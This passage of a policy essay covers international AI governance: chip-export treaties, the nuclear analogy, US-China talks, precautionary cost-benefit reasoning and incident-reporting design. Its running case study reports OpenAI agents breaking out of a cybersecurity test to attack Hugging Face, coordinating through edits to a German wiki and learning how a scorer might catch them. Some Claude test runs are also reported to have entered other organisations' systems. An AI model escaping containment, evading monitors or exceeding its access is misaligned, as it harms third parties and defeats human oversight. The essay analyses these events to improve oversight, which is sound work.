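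The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept inspections, because only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 each. Restricting chip imports would put strong pressure on most countries, but its effect on China is weakening. Asked about selling chips to China, Trump said that the Chinese would otherwise "make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy while China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

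In the allied partnership, the United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models together at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The Commerce Department's June order has since made allies harder to persuade. It cut off British, Japanese and Russian users alike from Anthropic's models, so an ally would want firm guarantees before giving up its own projects.

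Treaty proposals also differ widely on which models to control. Scholefield and colleagues found training thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Belfield puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote barely coherent stories, at about 2 × 10^21, so the strictest proposal would cover it. Another proposal would ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is a quarter of California's threshold, so the ban would include every model that California's law regulates. Governments that already allow such models are unlikely to sign either proposal.

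Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits above a threshold and let a network of government testing institutes pause development if the risk were unacceptable. But they acknowledge that no one yet knows how to build reliable and comprehensive tests. Without such tests, a government could easily suspect that a rival's testers had called its model dangerous to hold it back.

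### What can the nuclear comparison teach?

Two of these proposals, the International AI Agency and the Secure Chips Agreement, borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands, software is hard to detect, and companies do most of the AI research. They add that experts disagree about the dangers of AI and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

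Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that a country leading in AI would have rivals close behind it and little time left for safety research. This is a reason not to rely on guarded sites to protect a lead.

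Hatz also finds that nuclear history helps people take radical ideas seriously. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of the raw materials for atomic bombs and all dangerous nuclear work. Few diplomats would have considered such a scheme five years earlier. But Hatz chose works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so they were likely to find lessons there.

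The analogy is more convincing on why states cooperate than on how to inspect them. In the review, Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons. The others agreed not to acquire any, in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

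### When a threat to humanity gives way to national rivalry

Securitization usually concerns a danger to one state. Buzan and Wæver, two of the scholars who developed the theory, later used the word "macrosecuritization" for claims about threats to something larger, such as a civilisation or humanity as a whole. A minister who warns parliament about a foreign laboratory is securitizing AI for the nation. A president attempts macrosecuritization by telling other governments that any laboratory, including those at home, could lose control of a system, and asking every country to accept inspections. The president's audience includes rival governments, which also have to accept the claim.

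Nathan Alexander Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, asked why such attempts keep failing. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reprints his abstracts, gives the conclusion of his doctoral dissertation. The decisive factor is whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can act for humanity. An attempt fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears proposed three conditions that influence which fear wins:

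- how stable the distribution of power is between states
- how much influence the people who frame the danger have at home, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threat

He studied three cases in detail. The first was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, when all three conditions were unfavourable. The American monopoly was not going to last, the scientists who favoured control had lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the bomb, and Truman and Stalin distrusted each other. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

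The second was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and is usually counted as at least a partial success. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, partly because officials thought that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The convention had no inspectors to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

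The third case was AI from 2014 onwards. Sears studied it before most governments paid much attention to frontier models, so it offers little evidence about the summits of 2026.

His theory has two weaknesses. First, saying that agreements succeed when great powers agree comes close to repeating the question, so most of the explanation depends on his three conditions. Second, three detailed cases are too few to separate the effects of those conditions. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*) also criticize existing explanations as improvised case by case. They instead examine what it means to tell people that humanity's time may run out.

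Lewis-Jones (2025) notes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national and human survival are often intertwined, because no state survives the collapse of civilisation. Contrasting the two can therefore mislead. The superpowers supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely out of self-interest. The United States and China could likewise agree on AI without putting humanity first, if each feared an uncontrolled system in the other's laboratory as much as it feared falling behind.

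### The United States and China

There are signs that both governments see some shared danger. In September 2026 officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this their first AI dialogue, but Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, in talks that stopped after one round.

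At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The July attack on Hugging Face would be a good test of any definition, because it was serious enough to interest another government but began as a private company's internal mistake. Officials deciding whether to report it would also have to decide how much to reveal about an unreleased model.

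In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He said the countries were still establishing the warning channel. The September announcements had promised another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

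Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump announced afterwards that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

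The reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance. Even an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets is "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments say which decisions must stay in human hands.

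Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been renting in foreign data centres. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

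### The UN dialogue and China's proposals

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in the same resolution in August 2025. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first yearly meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments can use the dialogue to discuss the panel's findings and compare policies, but not to adopt binding rules. It does not cover military AI. The United States did not block the resolution, but a month later Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

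China wants the UN to play a larger role. In July 2025 it published an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a system centred on the UN in which all countries have equal access to the technology, and criticises export controls as "zero-sum" thinking. This position appeals to governments that have no frontier developers and worry more about being left behind than about losing control.

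However, a promise to spread AI conflicts with a promise to contain it. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A treaty limiting who may hold the most capable systems would require Chinese companies, and American companies that publish weights, to stop publishing their best models. American export controls have the opposite problem, because they contain the technology but offer excluded countries little in return.

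### What have states accepted so far?

The table compares the eight functions with the situation in December 2026. The middle column shows whether Ho and colleagues judged in 2023 that each function would reduce dangerous rivalry.

| Function | Would it reduce rivalry? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on safety | No | Government institutes cooperate on testing, with no shared laboratory |
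| Agreeing on opportunities and risks | No | Widely accepted, though the United States voted against the UN panel |
| Setting safety standards | No | Mostly voluntary principles and technical standards |
| Helping countries apply standards | No | Mostly offers of training and advice |
| Building frontier AI together | Maybe | No joint project |
| Sharing access to AI | Maybe | Governments and companies offer it on their own terms |
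| Monitoring compliance | Yes | Only within the European Union |
| Controlling inputs | Yes | The United States and some allies restrict chip technology, without China's agreement |

States have accepted the functions that commit them to little and have mostly refused the two that Ho and colleagues thought would reduce rivalry. The European Union is an important exception, since its 27 members let the European Commission demand information from developers and fine them, but those members already shared a court, a market and decades of law. The EU can also fine an American company that wants European customers. It has no such leverage over a government, or over a company that doesn't sell in Europe.

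Scientific advice has spread furthest between countries, because a government can sign a report without changing anything. Security cooperation has advanced in the narrow form of warnings between rivals. Common regulation has hardly begun outside the EU.

Warning another country about an incident is the function on which the United States and China have agreed most clearly, though it isn't among the eight. It takes little effort and doesn't require either side to admit inspectors. There are good precedents, such as the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. But direct contact works only if the other side responds, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

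Exchanging test methods, which Bessent also promised, will be harder. In a study of nuclear cooperation that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that governments need a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology, because explaining it can expose sensitive information. Similarly, sharing a test of whether a model can break into power grids shows a rival which weaknesses the testers know about. Sharing a method for keeping an AI agent inside its test environment reveals much less, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents has shown why both countries need such a method.

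## Which framework suits which risk, and how can they be combined?

A government warned about an AI system often has to decide how to respond before scientists agree on how dangerous the system is. A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis can help, and it also shows how much further research is worth and how long it is worth waiting for the results.

### Acting before the science is settled

The rule is to restrict a technology if

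*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of harm, *r* is the share of that chance the restriction removes, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the cost of the restriction.

In an invented example, a new model might help someone start an epidemic that would cost 1,000 billion dollars. The government could make the developer check the identity of anyone who asks the model detailed questions about viruses. The checks would halve the chance of the epidemic and cost 2 billion dollars, mostly in slower medical research. They are worth imposing if *p*, the chance of the epidemic without them, is above 2/500, or 0.4%.

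Now suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.55%, so imposing the checks at once prevents 2.75 billion dollars of expected damage, for a net gain of 0.75 billion. A government that learned the true figure first would impose the checks at 1% and gain 3 billion. At 0.1% it would skip them and gain nothing, because they would prevent only 0.5 billion of damage. Its average gain would be 1.5 billion, which is 0.75 billion more than if it had acted at once, so the knowledge is worth up to that much. The same sum would cover nearly nine years of the budget that Rosen and Covino want for CAISI, the American testing body.

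Research takes time, though, and people use the model in the meantime. The table shows the expected gain in billions of dollars, assuming that the danger and the cost of the checks both accrue evenly over ten years.

| Policy | Study takes 1 year | Study takes 3 years | Study takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the checks for all ten years | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
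| Impose the checks now, then decide again | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.13 |

If the study takes five years, waiting for it is no better than imposing the checks without any research. Imposing them now and reconsidering later is better than either, but only if officials lift the checks when the risk turns out to be low, and if the costs then stop. If the developer moves abroad as soon as the checks begin, the country can't recover the loss by lifting them. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the developer publishes the model's weights during the study, *r* falls almost to zero, and the result arrives too late to be of much use.

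### When nobody can state the probability

The example works because *p* has only two possible values. If some credible experts put it at 0.01% and others at 10%, the checks either lose 1.95 billion dollars or gain 48 billion, and an official can get the preferred answer by choosing which estimate to use. Averaging the estimates would help only if someone knew how much weight each expert deserved.

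*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that nobody can list all the harms frontier AI might cause. There is therefore no definite set of outcomes to assign probabilities to, and *L* is unknown as well. Drug regulators, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a drug causes it.

Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The American government makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Under their proposal, one team would write equally detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat this regularly, so that people would have considered more of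 the possible harms in advance. A detailed scenario can also reassure people by showing how many things would have to go wrong together. The estimates would still be judgements, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Underwriters also can't assess a harm that the scenario writers never think of.

Precaution means acting before there is proof of harm. A government can do this without settling on a single value for *p* by choosing the policy it would regret least in the worst case. With estimates from 0.01% to 10%, imposing the checks wastes at most 1.95 billion dollars, while leaving them out could forgo a gain of 48 billion, so the government should impose them. But if the highest credible estimate were 0.5%, leaving them out would forgo at most 0.5 billion, and under the same rule the government should not impose them. The decision therefore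 depends almost entirely on the highest estimate officials accept as credible, and companies and campaigners would both lobby over that. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that precaution offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is meant to address. They also warn that strict rules could push development to countries with less oversight.

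An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs. A developer might promise to keep a model off the market if tests show that it can guide a beginner through making a virus. People who disagree about how likely this is can still agree on what to do if it happens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set conditions of this kind for their own models.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these triggers cover one kind of hazard at a time and only the company's own decisions. He points out that none would clearly apply if a cyberattack disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems. Anthropic has also said that it may lower its required safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. Triggers also depend on reliable tests. If a government had promised to act once a model's time horizon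 passed 50 hours, METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have set off the trigger under two of METR's three ways of counting cheating, but not under its standard one.

Winter and Bullock, who also wrote *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, propose what they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate quickly and well. They would:

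- require developers to report on their models
- protect whistleblowers
- test models before release
- write definitions that agencies can update without a new law
- share information with allies
- publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights

Winter and Bullock think this would place only a negligible burden on companies, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. In the invented example, the government would pay to shorten the study and to be ready to act on the result.

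The proposal is persuasive to anyone who accepts its premises, including that the benefits of very powerful AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. Someone who doubts that has a reason to restrict development now. Preparation also doesn't remove the hardest decision, which is whether to act before the evidence is clear, because clear evidence may come only with the harm. Even an official with good information and wide powers would have had to act on one confusing alert to stop OpenAI's tests in June.

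The remaining option is to invest in resilience, which lowers *L* instead of *p*. If faster vaccine production halved the cost of the epidemic in the example, *p* would have to exceed 0.8% instead of 0.4% to justify the identity checks. Vaccine factories and spare transformers for the power grid also help against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers, so they can be worth buying even if the AI danger never appears. Companies still spend too little on such things because, as Mengesha explains, a company that slows down or keeps spare capacity pays the whole cost while the benefit is spread over everyone. Governments can pay instead. However, resilience helps little against a harm that nobody can repair.

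### Who should know, decide and enforce

These answers depend on institutions that can establish the facts, make decisions and enforce them, though one body doesn't have to do all three. The table shows the division of labour that seems best for each of the three groups of risks.

| Risk | Who should know | Who should decide | Who should enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries | Developers, and official testers with access to intelligence | A civilian regulator sets the conditions for release; security officials act in emergencies | The regulator against companies; police and intelligence agencies against attackers |
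| Accidental loss of control | Developers' engineers, independent investigators and scientists, with most findings public | A civilian regulator, with a named official who can stop a test | The regulator; cyber defence agencies contain attacks in progress |
| Failures across many systems | The supervisors of banks, power companies and other industries, and scientists who study how AI systems interact | Those supervisors, on shared scientific advice | The same supervisors |

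For misuse, the security framework works best for identifying and pursuing attackers. It is less suited to controlling developers, as the June order against Anthropic showed when it shut out allies but did not restrict American criminals. Biology and hacking also need different treatment. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, so testers should report flaws to them quickly. An epidemic spreads faster than factories can make a vaccine, so it is more reasonable to keep biological findings secret for longer.

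Loss of control involves no adversary at first, so secrecy is less useful and sharing lessons with other developers is more useful. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If officials had classified the OpenAI incident, Anthropic might never have looked. Openness also carries a risk, since some of the July agents learned from a published paper how the scorer might catch them. Investigators should therefore publish what went wrong but keep the details of future tests private.

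The evidence on failures across many systems is so thin that scientists should have the largest role at first. Each bank supervisor can see which AI models its own banks use, but a dangerous shared dependence may show up only in a list that covers banks, power companies and hospitals together, so somebody has to keep one. The United States already assigns each critical industry a federal agency that brings its operators together to share information, which Mengesha treats as a template for AI. A security agency adds little here unless someone exploits the shared weakness on purpose.

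### How governments responded to the Hugging Face incident

In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Under the division above, a civilian regulator should have led the response, with help from cyber defenders and scientists. The table lists the best-documented steps public bodies took in 2026.

| Date | Body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | European Commission | Confirmed that OpenAI had notified it |
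| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Said that the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report |
| 1 September | European Commission | Confirmed formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers |
| Around 30 September | US Senate | Heard testimony on who is liable |
| 9 October | EU Scientific Panel | Held a special meeting on loss of control |
| 16 October | CAISI, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA | Issued voluntary guidance on control incidents |
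| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

The European Commission came closest to acting as a lead regulator. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each notified them privately before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers over these companies only took effect on 2 August. It sent formal requests within a month of that date, as ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports.

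*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the law and imposed no penalty.

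It isn't clear whether the AI Act applies to the July test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers whom Constantin and Hardwareluxx mention think this exemption covers the test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the European market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

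Maarten Herbosch also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting 12 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. According to the European Commission, the members discussed loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, is also a member, so the panel had direct access to someone who had read the agents' records. Few advisory bodies have such access. But the AI Office had already started asking questions by the time the panel met.

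American senators heard mostly about who was to blame for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told them the published accounts "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But federal prosecutors in a hacking case have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't consider a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, thinks a company can use lack of knowledge as a defence only once, because after its agents have broken into other systems it knows they can do it again. Other experts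 suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such attacks as unfair or deceptive business practices.

Some of this disagreement is about framing. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea of an AI going rogue because people at OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI blames a systemic failure of security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). Under both descriptions, the attack is more an industrial accident than a crime, and accident law usually holds a company responsible without proof of a guilty mind. California's attorney general took roughly that approach when he sued for public nuisance.

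Some steps are missing from every country's response. No government seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. The most detailed accounts came from OpenAI and from outside investigators it let in on agreed terms, because no American agency has a standing duty to investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Scientific bodies met, but none had the authority to collect its own evidence.

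Nobody had connected the earlier warnings, either. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to a German website for software developers, where they left one another results and links, according to ABC Color. The edits stopped about a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. Four outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. If someone had noticed and reported it in June, a regulator could have asked OpenAI before the break-in how its agents were reaching the internet.

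### Handing a risk from one body to another

Hand-overs fail in ordinary workplaces too. When nine hospitals in the United States and Canada trained junior paediatric doctors to hand over patients in a standard format at each shift change, preventable injuries fell by about 30%. Hospitals change shifts every day, but agencies may face a serious AI incident only once in several years, so they need to agree on the format beforehand.

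The first thing to share is information about incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI. Several American states have since passed reporting laws, but New York and Illinois copied the definition that kept the July attack out of California's system. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under this definition a company must establish that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk had risen before it has to report anything. Reports are meant to help people find that out. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a safety failure.

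Europe's system also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the voluntary code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, so there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone. OpenAI filed a report about the German website anyway, but the Commission wouldn't say when it was filed.

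Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers a neater definition of an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a safety case arguing that it doesn't threaten national security, and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate containment and later order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet during tests, it would have had to report the first time one did, in late May, even though nobody was hurt. Ortega limits the scheme to models already on sale, but notes that developers could write the same kind of case for models they use only internally, which is where a safety case would have mattered in July.

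Companies will report more if reporting takes little effort and carries little risk for them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and a full account once the emergency is over, and that they be allowed to combine minor incidents into anonymous periodic reports. Under the EU's rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports also have to reach people who can use them. Some American state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a worrying finding could stay in a small state office. The EU's law allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it, and Arnold and Llerena want the United States to do the same.

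**Agreed triggers.** A trigger says which body takes over when a given event occurs. Nuclear regulators already use a common scale, from zero to seven, to tell one another how serious an event is. For an AI agent that escapes from a test, a set of triggers might look like this:

| What happens | Who hears about it | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment but harms nobody | The regulator within three days; other developers get an anonymous summary | The developer |
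| An agent enters another organisation's systems | The victim and the cyber defence agency at once, the regulator within a day | The cyber defence agency contains the attack; the regulator can order the developer to stop the test |
| Evidence appears that a foreign state or a criminal steered the agent | Intelligence agencies and the police | Security officials, while the regulator keeps its authority over the developer |
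| The attack is over | Scientists and the public | Independent investigators, who publish a report by a set date |

The triggers have to be facts that even a tired engineer can recognise. OpenAI's staff misjudged the importance of the message board, but recognising that an agent has connected to the internet doesn't require that kind of judgement. If the connection in late May had counted as a trigger, the regulator would have had about six weeks to react before the attack on Hugging Face.

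**Emergency plans.** *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's employees worry that an internal model is becoming uncontrollable but don't know whom in government to call. It recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clear division of duties between agencies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, CNAS, November 2025) proposes making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, with a working group run jointly by the president's science office and the National Security Council. It also recommends that officials and companies rehearse incidents together and review each real one afterwards.

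One organisation's plan can undermine another's. For example, a cloud company might plan to wipe a compromised computer immediately, destroying records that investigators were counting on. Mengesha proposes a public registry that would collect such plans so that conflicts and gaps could be found. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a set of given scenarios, and when. Those that filed good plans might get cheaper computing power or lighter supervision. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. However, companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, because precise promises limit their options. A joint drill tests a plan better than any written review, because an organisation with a vague plan would have no specific actions to carry out.

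**Expiry dates.** Exceptional powers are easiest to justify for a short time, while nobody knows how serious the risk is. The policy in the invented example of imposing checks now and deciding again after the study follows this reasoning, but it loses its advantage if nobody revisits the decision. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had no end date. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, when ministers must make new ones to continue the powers.

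An expiry date does little to limit a power if the people who hold it can renew it themselves. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. A court or legislature could instead decide whether to extend an agency's power over an AI model, and the agency would have to show its evidence, in a closed session if necessary. The review would also give scientists a deadline for delivering whatever findings they can.

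### The case against combining

Every additional body makes it easier for each one to assume that another is dealing with the problem, whereas a single agency would at least know that it was responsible. After the June order against Anthropic, for example, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau told Congress that analysing the danger was CAISI's job. A regulator that forwards an incident report to five agencies may feel that it has done its part. Companies can also exploit the confusion by dealing with whichever agency is friendliest.

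Naming one leader for each stage answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help when an incident fits two stages at once, as real ones often will. On 13 July nobody could have said whether the intruder at Hugging Face was a runaway test, a criminal's tool or a foreign spy. The simplest solution is for the cyber defence agency to lead by default until someone can show what kind of incident it is. A single agency would face the same problem, since its departments would have to settle which of them leads.

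The other danger is that security crowds out other priorities. In 2003 the United States moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Most of the department's money for local emergency services went to preparing for terrorism. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, and FEMA was slow and disorganised. City and state officials failed too, so the move wasn't the only cause, but floods had lost priority to deliberate attacks.

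The same thing could happen to accidents with AI. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force reports to the president, who wants America to stay ahead, and the Justice Department's new task force focuses on people who misuse AI. Neither has a clear reason to spend money on AI agents that escape by accident. But security officials bring money and attention that a small testing body can't get alone. If Vinh Nguyen is right that they will demand control after a serious attack, keeping them out now might only mean they arrive later, without a plan.

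After Hurricane Katrina, Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security. In 2006 it wrote FEMA's mission into law, barred the department from diverting its resources, and gave its head the right to advise the president directly in a disaster. Similar protection for CAISI would mean a legal duty to test for loss of control and a testing budget that no security body could redirect.
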